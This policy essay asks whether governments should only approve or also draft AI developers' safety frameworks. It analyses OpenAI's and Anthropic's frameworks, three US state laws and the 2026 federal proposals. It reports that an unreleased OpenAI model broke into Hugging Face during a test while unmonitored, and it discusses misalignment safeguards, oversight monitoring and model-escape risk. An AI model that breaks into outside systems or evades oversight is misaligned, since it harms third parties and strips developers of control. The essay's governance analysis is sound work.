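# Should governments only approve or reject AI developers' safety frameworks, or also draft them?

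## Safety frameworks and the powers a reviewer can hold

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce the severe risks that could come from its frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both published their first in 2023. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

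AI developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe now have to decide how much say a public body should have over them. US state laws currently let developers write their frameworks without anyone's approval. A government that wants more control could let a reviewer approve or reject a framework, or also let the reviewer change or write it. Regulators of fisheries, coal mines, banks and online platforms have already worked under such arrangements, so there is a record to study.

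### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all the usual parts. The company is replacing it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thinks the document fits the systems it is building. The 2025 version still appears to be in use, though. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI rated a new model "Critical" in cybersecurity under its safety framework.

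OpenAI's framework starts with the three risk domains it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit these criteria.

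Each domain has capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

Evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and decides in advance which scores count as warning signs. It can also add slower work, such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

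If a model reaches High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and if it reaches Critical, they must do so during development too. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

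That condition became relevant in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That summer it paused some frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August restarted a large training run it had held back. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI made all these decisions itself. It did tell the White House about the delay, and an official there described that to Axios as voluntary. The checks have since become stricter but remain internal. By November OpenAI required a safety review before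 a model could move from one stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and the advisory group and the board committee could oversee these reviews.

Other frameworks are structured differently. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures to keep the risk acceptable. The version in effect since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with procedures for outside review. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework (2026) and restructured it on its own authority.

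### Adequacy and compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes two jobs an outside reviewer might do. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risks. A developer can pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review if its framework is weak.

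For Astra, a compliance reviewer would want the date OpenAI specified safeguards at the Critical standard and a list of the development work done before that date. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the halt on development should begin earlier, as soon as the company cannot rule out the capability.

Loose wording makes it hard to separate checking compliance from judging adequacy. A reviewer can't check whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced a risk without first deciding how much reduction is sufficient. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. Four weeks after the designation, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather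 than a commitment, a compliance reviewer would have trouble calling this a breach.

Control over the wording therefore matters even to someone who cares only about compliance, but it does not replace inspection. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know much more about what happens in practice than governments do, or even their own board. Even a reviewer who wrote the framework may need internal reports, staff interviews and access to technical systems to find out what is happening.

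### Five degrees of power

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. A public reviewer might well object to this clause, but could act on that objection only as far as the law allows.

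| Power | What the reviewer may do | What happens to the rivals clause |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Require the developer to publish its framework | It stays. Journalists, customers and critics can complain about it. |
| Approve or reject (veto-only review) | Accept or refuse the text as submitted | The reviewer accepts the clause or refuses the whole framework, good parts included. |
| Reject with written reasons and recommendations | Refuse the text, explain the fault and suggest a remedy | The developer learns that this clause is the obstacle and decides how to repair it. |
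| Amend | Change the text and put the changed version into force | The reviewer strikes the clause, or adds a duty to notify the government first. The rest stands. |
| Draft | Write the binding text | The clause exists only if the government writes one. |

Written reasons change a veto a good deal. After a bare refusal the developer has to guess what went wrong, and may guess wrong more than once. Reasons can also turn into dictation. Suppose the reviewer recommends an exact sentence and refuses every draft that lacks it. The developer types the sentence, but the government has in effect written it, and a reviewer who may only say yes or no on paper is now drafting. Approval on conditions can work the same way. (Scholars of regulation use the name enforced self-regulation for a system in which each firm writes its own rules and a regulator approves them or sends them back.)

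### What happens after a rejection

The power of a veto depends on the default outcome, which is the rule that applies when no plan has approval. Suppose a town must approve the safety plan for a fireworks display, and rejects it. If the display is allowed to go ahead anyway, the organiser has lost very little and will probably put less work into next year's plan. If last year's plan stays in force, the town gets whatever it settled for last year. If the display can't happen without an approved plan, the organiser has a strong reason to come back quickly with a better one.

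When a reviewer rejects an AI developer's new safety framework, keeping the old one in force is an awkward default because frameworks go out of date so quickly. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its existing framework no longer suited its models. If a public reviewer had then rejected a mediocre replacement, the unsuitable framework would have stayed in force. Banning the developer from operating without an approved framework avoids that problem, but this would harm the developer and its customers so much that a reviewer may approve frameworks it thinks weak rather than impose a ban. The law could instead provide for backstop drafting, in which the government writes the framework itself if the developer fails to produce an acceptable one.

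### Two meanings of "government drafting"

People can misunderstand each other when they argue about government drafting because the phrase covers two different tasks. A government could write OpenAI's framework, including the company's thresholds, tests and internal chain of decision-making. Or it could write a minimum standard that every covered developer's own framework has to satisfy.

A government can write the standard that frameworks must meet without drafting the frameworks themselves. For example, the standard could require every developer to name the level of cyberattack capability at which it will stop development until it has safeguards against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI could probably meet that requirement with something close to its Critical threshold. Anthropic could meet it with a different threshold and defend that choice in its risk reports.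 Each company would choose its own tests.

The more detailed a standard is, the less it leaves developers to write. If it specified the capability level, the test and the passing score, little would remain. Without a standard, a reviewer with a veto has only its own opinion to go on, and developers cannot know in advance what will pass. Somebody should therefore write a standard even under veto-only review, and if the government does, it may end up doing much of the drafting.

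On 30 November 2026, OpenAI urged other leading developers to set shared standards, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing the next capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The appeal leaves open whether industry or government would draft the standards.

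### The case for a veto and the case for drafting

One argument for limiting governments to a veto is that a developer's staff know their own models and outsiders mostly do not. That knowledge also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that developers must keep testing and refining because models, the understanding of them, and attackers' methods all change. By August 2026 OpenAI had a monitoring system that samples every token (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system requires about 20% more computing, Constantin reported, and OpenAI made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. A defender of the veto would doubt that any ministry could have drafted that requirement in time, or could revise it quickly enough when a better method appeared. A second argument is that companies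 will be more committed to plans they write themselves. A company has to understand a plan to write it, but may learn only how to satisfy the inspector if the government supplies one. It also cannot blame the government for flaws in a plan that it wrote.

Supporters of government drafting argue that a reviewer who can only approve or reject must choose between the developer's text and the default outcome. A developer that wants to do as little as possible therefore only has to offer a text the reviewer prefers to the default. Even a reviewer who knows exactly which safeguard is missing cannot add it. Competition also encourages developers to do less, and OpenAI's rivals clause makes it fairly clear that another company's carelessness could loosen OpenAI's own requirements.

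Developers also sometimes know less than the argument for a veto assumes. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Most of the people who would suffer from a severe failure are outside the company and have no seat on its Safety Advisory Group. On this view, a public body should decide how much risk those people have to bear, and should be able to put that decision into binding text.

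### Three questions for every case

Much of this disagreement is about how firms and regulators behave, and other industries offer some evidence. The same three questions apply to each industry and to the AI laws and bills.

Approval rates are poor evidence of how good the plans were, since a lenient reviewer can pass anything. It is more informative to check whether the plans covered the hazards that later caused trouble, or whether rejected plans improved when resubmitted. Falling accident numbers are also some evidence, but accidents fall for many reasons.

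Ownership here means the degree to which a firm understands its safety framework and acts on it without being forced. OpenAI lost time and computing power in the Astra slowdown, which no regulator ordered, so the slowdown is some evidence of ownership. But the company was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of its caution came from the framework.

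If a model does serious harm after its developer has followed an approved framework exactly, it can be hard to establish who is responsible for the framework's content. The developer can point to the approval, and the regulator can reply that it only judged what the developer submitted. If the regulator has amended the framework, responsibility is even harder to assign, because the sentence that failed may have depended on one that someone else wrote.

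## US state laws that let developers write frameworks without approval

In California, New York and Illinois, developers write their own safety frameworks and no official has to approve them, so it is fairly clear who is responsible for the content. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

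The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation for a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they already amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models there as everywhere else. A federal law could still override them.

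### What developers have to write

All three laws require "large frontier developers" to write a framework. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first defined the group by computing power and switched to California's revenue test in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

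SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors and recognised standards, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), responds to safety incidents, and governs this work internally. The framework must also explain when the developer will update it and how the developer manages risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

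The framework has to address "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. The 50-person threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. A developer that used only OpenAI's definition could ignore an attack that would kill 200 people, and California could reasonably object that the developer's framework was incomplete.

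California would have much less to object to if the framework covered such an attack, but did so badly. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. A developer could write that it will test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with a short multiple-choice quiz. The test would be poor, but the developer would still have described its approach, and including the quiz questions would make the description detailed.

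### Whether an official can reject a framework

None of the three texts lets an official reject a framework because it is too weak. The closest thing in California is a lawsuit, which only the Attorney General can bring, seeking a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that omitted the security of model weights would not be compliant. The Attorney General could perhaps also argue that one empty sentence on the subject describes nothing. But a court that agreed would only be enforcing the duty to describe, because SB 53 sets no standard for how much security is enough.

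New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This resembles licensing, but the statement's listed contents are only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office doesn't automatically receive developers' frameworks, but under *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it "may consider" requiring developers to submit them.

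The same section lets the office write rules to implement the law. A bold office might use this power to define what it means to describe a safeguard "in detail", which would be a small step towards a minimum standard. It seems doubtful that the office could also demand particular safeguards, since the legislature's stated aim was more transparency.

Large developers must also send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents. An official could conclude from these reports that a framework is failing. The official could then publicise general findings or recommend a change in the law, but could not order the developer to rewrite the framework.

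The developer, by contrast, can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification, but nobody has to accept the justification.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
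| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Compulsory annual audit by an outsider | No | No | Yes, of compliance |
| Official who may reject a framework as inadequate | None | None | None |

The penalties cover failing to publish the required documents, failing to report incidents, making false or misleading statements about risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. They are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million but cut them in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster. An Attorney General might count several violations in one episode, but the publicity would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

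### Auditors in Illinois and verifiers in California

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could limit note-taking.

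The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

This is the kind of compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe. Since the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor has to check that they do. The auditor may recommend better procedures for complying, but has no stated duty to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a developer had promised only to give every model the multiple-choice quiz, and did so, the auditor could pass the developer on that point.

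The audit is still useful because an auditor with access to internal records can often tell whether the tests took place, which a state official can't learn from reading the published framework.

California took a different approach to outside checks in two laws that its governor signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" under the state's Government Operations Agency, with requirements for the verifiers' expertise. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as the journalist Richard Ramos reported.

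An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the state a larger role. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standards concerned whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards concerned whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. Developers would still have written their own frameworks, but the commission would have had to define good practice in writing.

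A voluntary scheme is weak because a developer that expects a bad verdict can choose not to take part. A good verdict may be worth having if customers or insurers ask for one. But neither law, as its sponsors and the press describe it, gives a verifier or a registered auditor the power to stop a developer from using a framework.

### Anthropic drops a commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how much a developer can change under these rules. Earlier versions committed the company to pause developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with the safety roadmap and the regular risk reports. Anthropic would now consider a delay under narrower conditions, and would not delay unilaterally if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also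 separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. When it announced the new version, Anthropic added that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds the original policy relied on. It also thought that a single company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that very capable models would need.

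Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, read a draft and told TIME the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with models' capabilities. He welcomed the risk reports, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, which is when the new version lets Anthropic continue.

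SB 53 was already in force, but at most it required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both at once. The law may not have required even that, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, to meet California's requirements and continued to treat the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under the law, the promise to pause may never have been enforceable in California.

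Either way, an official who thought the promise essential could not have kept it in force. The official could have done so with a veto and a rule that the old text stands until the regulator approves a new one. Anthropic would then have been bound by a commitment that it no longer believed in and that its competitors had not made. It might have obeyed, or it might have put its effort into arguing that its safeguards were "adequate". The episode also shows that a developer won't necessarily keep a promise because it wrote it. Anthropic wrote the original promise voluntarily and still gave it up when it became burdensome.

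### How good the frameworks are

No American regulator has rejected a framework and sent it back, so there are no rejected versions to compare these frameworks with. The best available evidence comes from outside graders.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in established safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of.

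The graders arrived at these percentages by comparing the frameworks with an ideal that borrows from much older industries, and some of its criteria may be premature for AI. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the yearly probability that a model helps someone build a weapon, so a company may decline to publish a number out of honesty. The percentages also rate only the documents, and a company's actual safeguards could be better or worse than those it describes.

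Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks. This suggests that letting developers experiment has produced good ideas, but that those ideas don't spread very well on their own, even though every company can read the others' frameworks for free.

For the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with a C+ each. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its views may affect what it chooses to measure, but its panel and Stelling's team reached broadly similar conclusions by different methods.

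Both assessments appeared in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they cover frameworks written when nobody could penalise developers for breaking their own rules. They can't show whether the new laws have made frameworks better or worse.

### A dispute over one sentence

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. The group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for a model at that level. Misalignment here means the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer.

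OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it intended to clarify it.

OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, interpreted it after it had become inconvenient, and could then rewrite it, though the company's reading may well be what its staff had meant all along. The Midas Project could complain publicly but could not sue, because SB 53 leaves penalties to the Attorney General. An Illinois-style auditor would have had to choose between the two readings before assessing compliance.

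A regulator that approved frameworks in advance might have asked OpenAI what the sentence meant before anyone had to apply it to a model. It might also have missed the ambiguity, as OpenAI apparently had, because ambiguities are much easier to notice once a case depends on how they are read.

### Precise promises and vague ones

The dispute suggests that making a developer's own text binding gives developers a reason to write vague commitments. Suppose two developers monitor their training runs equally well. The first promises in its framework that its system will raise an alert within 30 minutes of dangerous activity, while the second promises "monitoring appropriate to the level of risk". If both systems fail for two hours one night, the first developer has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, but the second can argue that the gap was appropriate to the risk that night.

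The law gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a framework both tells the public what the developer intends to do and sets the terms on which the state can penalise the developer. A more detailed framework informs the public better but puts the developer at greater risk of penalties. An annual audit could strengthen this incentive, because an auditor can find more deviations from precise commitments.

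Several things discourage vague frameworks. The ten required topics stop a developer from leaving out a subject, and New York's demand for detail may make the emptiest phrases risky. Vague wording also carries some legal risk because a developer cannot be sure that a court will read "appropriate" generously, whereas a company that promised 30 minutes and kept to it can prove that it did. Customers, employees and outside graders can also reward precision. And since a developer may change its framework at any time, it can make a specific commitment now and weaken the commitment later, as long as it publishes the change and a reason.

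Being able to revise a framework makes it less risky for a developer to make precise promises, but it also makes those promises less reliable. A developer that expects to miss a target can change the target first. It has 30 days to publish the change, so the public might learn of it only after the developer has acted on it.

Nobody has shown how strong the incentive to be vague is in practice. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks lacked numbers and firm stopping points before any state could enforce them, so legal liability can't be the main cause of that vagueness. Anthropic's separate compliance document is better evidence of this incentive, since it keeps the company's more ambitious text out of its legal filing. But a company might also want a separate document just to keep its filings tidy. A better test would compare, topic by topic, how many commitments that an auditor could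 check the same developers made before and after January 2026.

The case for not requiring approval is strongest where methods change quickly, because these laws let a developer add a better method to its framework the same day. Anthropic was able to replace a system of thresholds with one built on risk reports, and outsiders can now compare the two. Developers may also be more candid when nobody has to approve what they write. Anthropic admitted that the science behind its old thresholds was weaker than it had hoped, and a company that needed a regulator's approval might not have disclosed that.

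Speed and candour are weaker reasons for letting developers decide how much danger the public should accept than for letting them choose monitoring methods. A limit on acceptable risk need not change every time a monitoring method improves. Under all three state laws, a developer chooses both its monitoring software and its definition of acceptable risk, and the state can only hold it to what it wrote.

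## Federal proposals of 2026 and who would set the standard

Most federal proposals of 2026 would take part of the decision about acceptable risk away from developers, but none would have officials write a company's framework. They differ on who would write the standard for frameworks, who would judge whether a framework meets it, and who could stop a release if it doesn't. Congress has passed none of them. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

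Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal, House bill H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department writes minimum requirements for frameworks, developers write the frameworks, and private verifiers judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

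A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue the minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. A frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, much as in Illinois. A developer that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges adequacy and reports at least every six months.

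The Under Secretary's requirements must address the topics that the bill lists for frameworks, which closely follow those in the state laws. The bill doesn't specify how demanding the requirements should be. A cautious Under Secretary could ask only for fuller descriptions, while a more ambitious one could try to require every developer to have biologists test a model before release.

These requirements also may not be enforceable. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating its section on frameworks, but that section lists its own requirements and does not mention the Under Secretary's. A developer that covered every listed topic but ignored one of the Under Secretary's requirements might argue that it owed no penalty. A court could well disagree, since minimum requirements that nobody has to meet would be pointless. Adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

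The IVO applies a different test, which Congress would write into the law. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that speeds up cancer research could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than one that writes advertisements. But there is no agreed way to weigh a faster cure against a small chance of a biological attack, so the result depends heavily on who makes the judgment.

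In practice the IVO would set the standard. Each applicant for a licence submits a plan with the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, and the Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding every element of the plan adequate. This is something like veto-only review, but under the bill the government reviews the verifiers' plans, not the developers' frameworks.

### One adverse finding, day by day

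Suppose the developer that tests its models' knowledge of biological weapons only with a multiple-choice quiz is large enough to need an IVO. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the IVO could object to the quiz itself.

On 1 March the developer and the Under Secretary receive the IVO's report. The IVO has found the quiz inadequate and recommends that specialists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help out of each model. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation. The developer replies that it will add 20 questions to the quiz. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and on 22 March it says the extra questions are not enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a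 redacted copy of the original report.

After that, the developer can apparently go on using the quiz, because the bill has no penalty for declining to adopt a correction. The bill does penalise a developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it, or report and publish on time, and for material misstatements in the report to the Under Secretary.

Two phrases in the bill suggest otherwise. One clause mentions "corrective action obligations", which implies that some exist. Another requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is in a list about licensing IVOs, so it may well refer to an IVO's own failings. A third clause suggests that the drafters expected some developers to refuse to make corrections. It lets an IVO keep its licence after a model it verified turns out to be too risky, provided the IVO had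 recommended an adequate correction and the developer had failed to carry it out.

The developer would still face some pressure. The Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time to check on the correction. Journalists can read the redacted report, and if someone later used the model to make a weapon, a plaintiff's lawyer would emphasize the warning. If the developer adds the correction to its framework, the law requires it to comply, at least until it rewrites the framework.

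Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, saw a similar gap. When the bill appeared, Fathom (2026) asked for a fuller range of government tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Emergency orders

The government's strongest power under the FRONTIER Act is an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release, or use inside the company if any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

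A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can follow it with a 90-day final order and renew the final order with fresh findings. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A bold Secretary might use that reading to try to stop the developer that has the quiz. However, courts could set the order aside if they found it arbitrary, and most readers of the bill, including Fathom, seem to treat the power as meant for real emergencies.

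The Secretary can also limit an order to models that lack "specified safeguards". An order might forbid a company to release a model until specialists have tested it for two weeks. The company's framework would not change, but the government would in effect have written a requirement for that model. Under this bill, officials can make recommendations binding only after they find that an emergency exists.

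### Government standards that may not fall

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to write the standard in more detail and to judge for itself whether frameworks are adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. The plan would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

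Developers would supply evidence and advice, because they have the deepest technical expertise, but ARI insists that "input is different from authorship". Developers would still write their own frameworks. Each framework would have to address five areas: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattack, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each, the developer would state how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, which results would require it to act, and when it will notify the government.

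A regulator with these powers could rule that a multiple-choice quiz is never a sufficient test for biological weapons. The developer would then have to find a better test, though it could choose which one.

ARI's standards can rise but not fall. If one company shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next cycle. This addresses the slow spread of good practices that Stelling and colleagues found. It might also discourage companies from showing what they can do, since a company that publishes a costly safeguard may find itself legally bound to keep it. (It might not mind so much if its competitors were bound too.)

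A minimum standard that can't be lowered also makes mistakes harder to undo. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement when safety science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. That is sensible if someone can measure the margin, but for many of these risks nobody can yet. A regulator that had required a useless test might have trouble proving that dropping it was safe.

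Like Homewood and colleagues, ARI would eventually let private verifiers check compliance, but would never let the government delegate the judgment of whether a framework is adequate. At first, government examiners would do all the work. If a good market of verifiers develops, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk, and the government would also examine the developer. In the last phase, the government could assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners, but would still do a share of the examinations in every area.

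Officials could penalise a developer for a deficient framework but would not rewrite it. Frameworks would have to state the conditions for stopping work. ARI suggests, for example, that development or deployment should halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. That default would give an examiner's objection much more force than an IVO's recommendation has under the FRONTIER Act. It would also give examiners considerable power to delay a product by disputing a safeguard, and the blueprint sets no deadline for resolving disputes.

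On 16 September, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations and for states to remain free to go further. They did not ask for officials to draft or approve individual frameworks, so developers could still write their own under these proposals.

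### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, before its model broke into Hugging Face. The plan starts from the principle that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and the coalition would probably accept that. But the plan leaves most decisions about a particular model to its developer.

Companies would write and publish frameworks, as they do under the state laws, and an independent third party would audit their compliance every year. The new element is a compulsory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tests some models under voluntary agreements. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release and recommend improvements. It could not approve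 or block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan therefore resembles the FRONTIER Act in how it ordinarily handles a bad finding. Under both, an outsider makes recommendations, the developer responds, and the public can compare the two. The main difference is that OpenAI would have a government body evaluate the model before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act has a private IVO evaluate the company's whole safety system on a regular schedule. OpenAI's plan also has no equivalent of the Act's emergency order.

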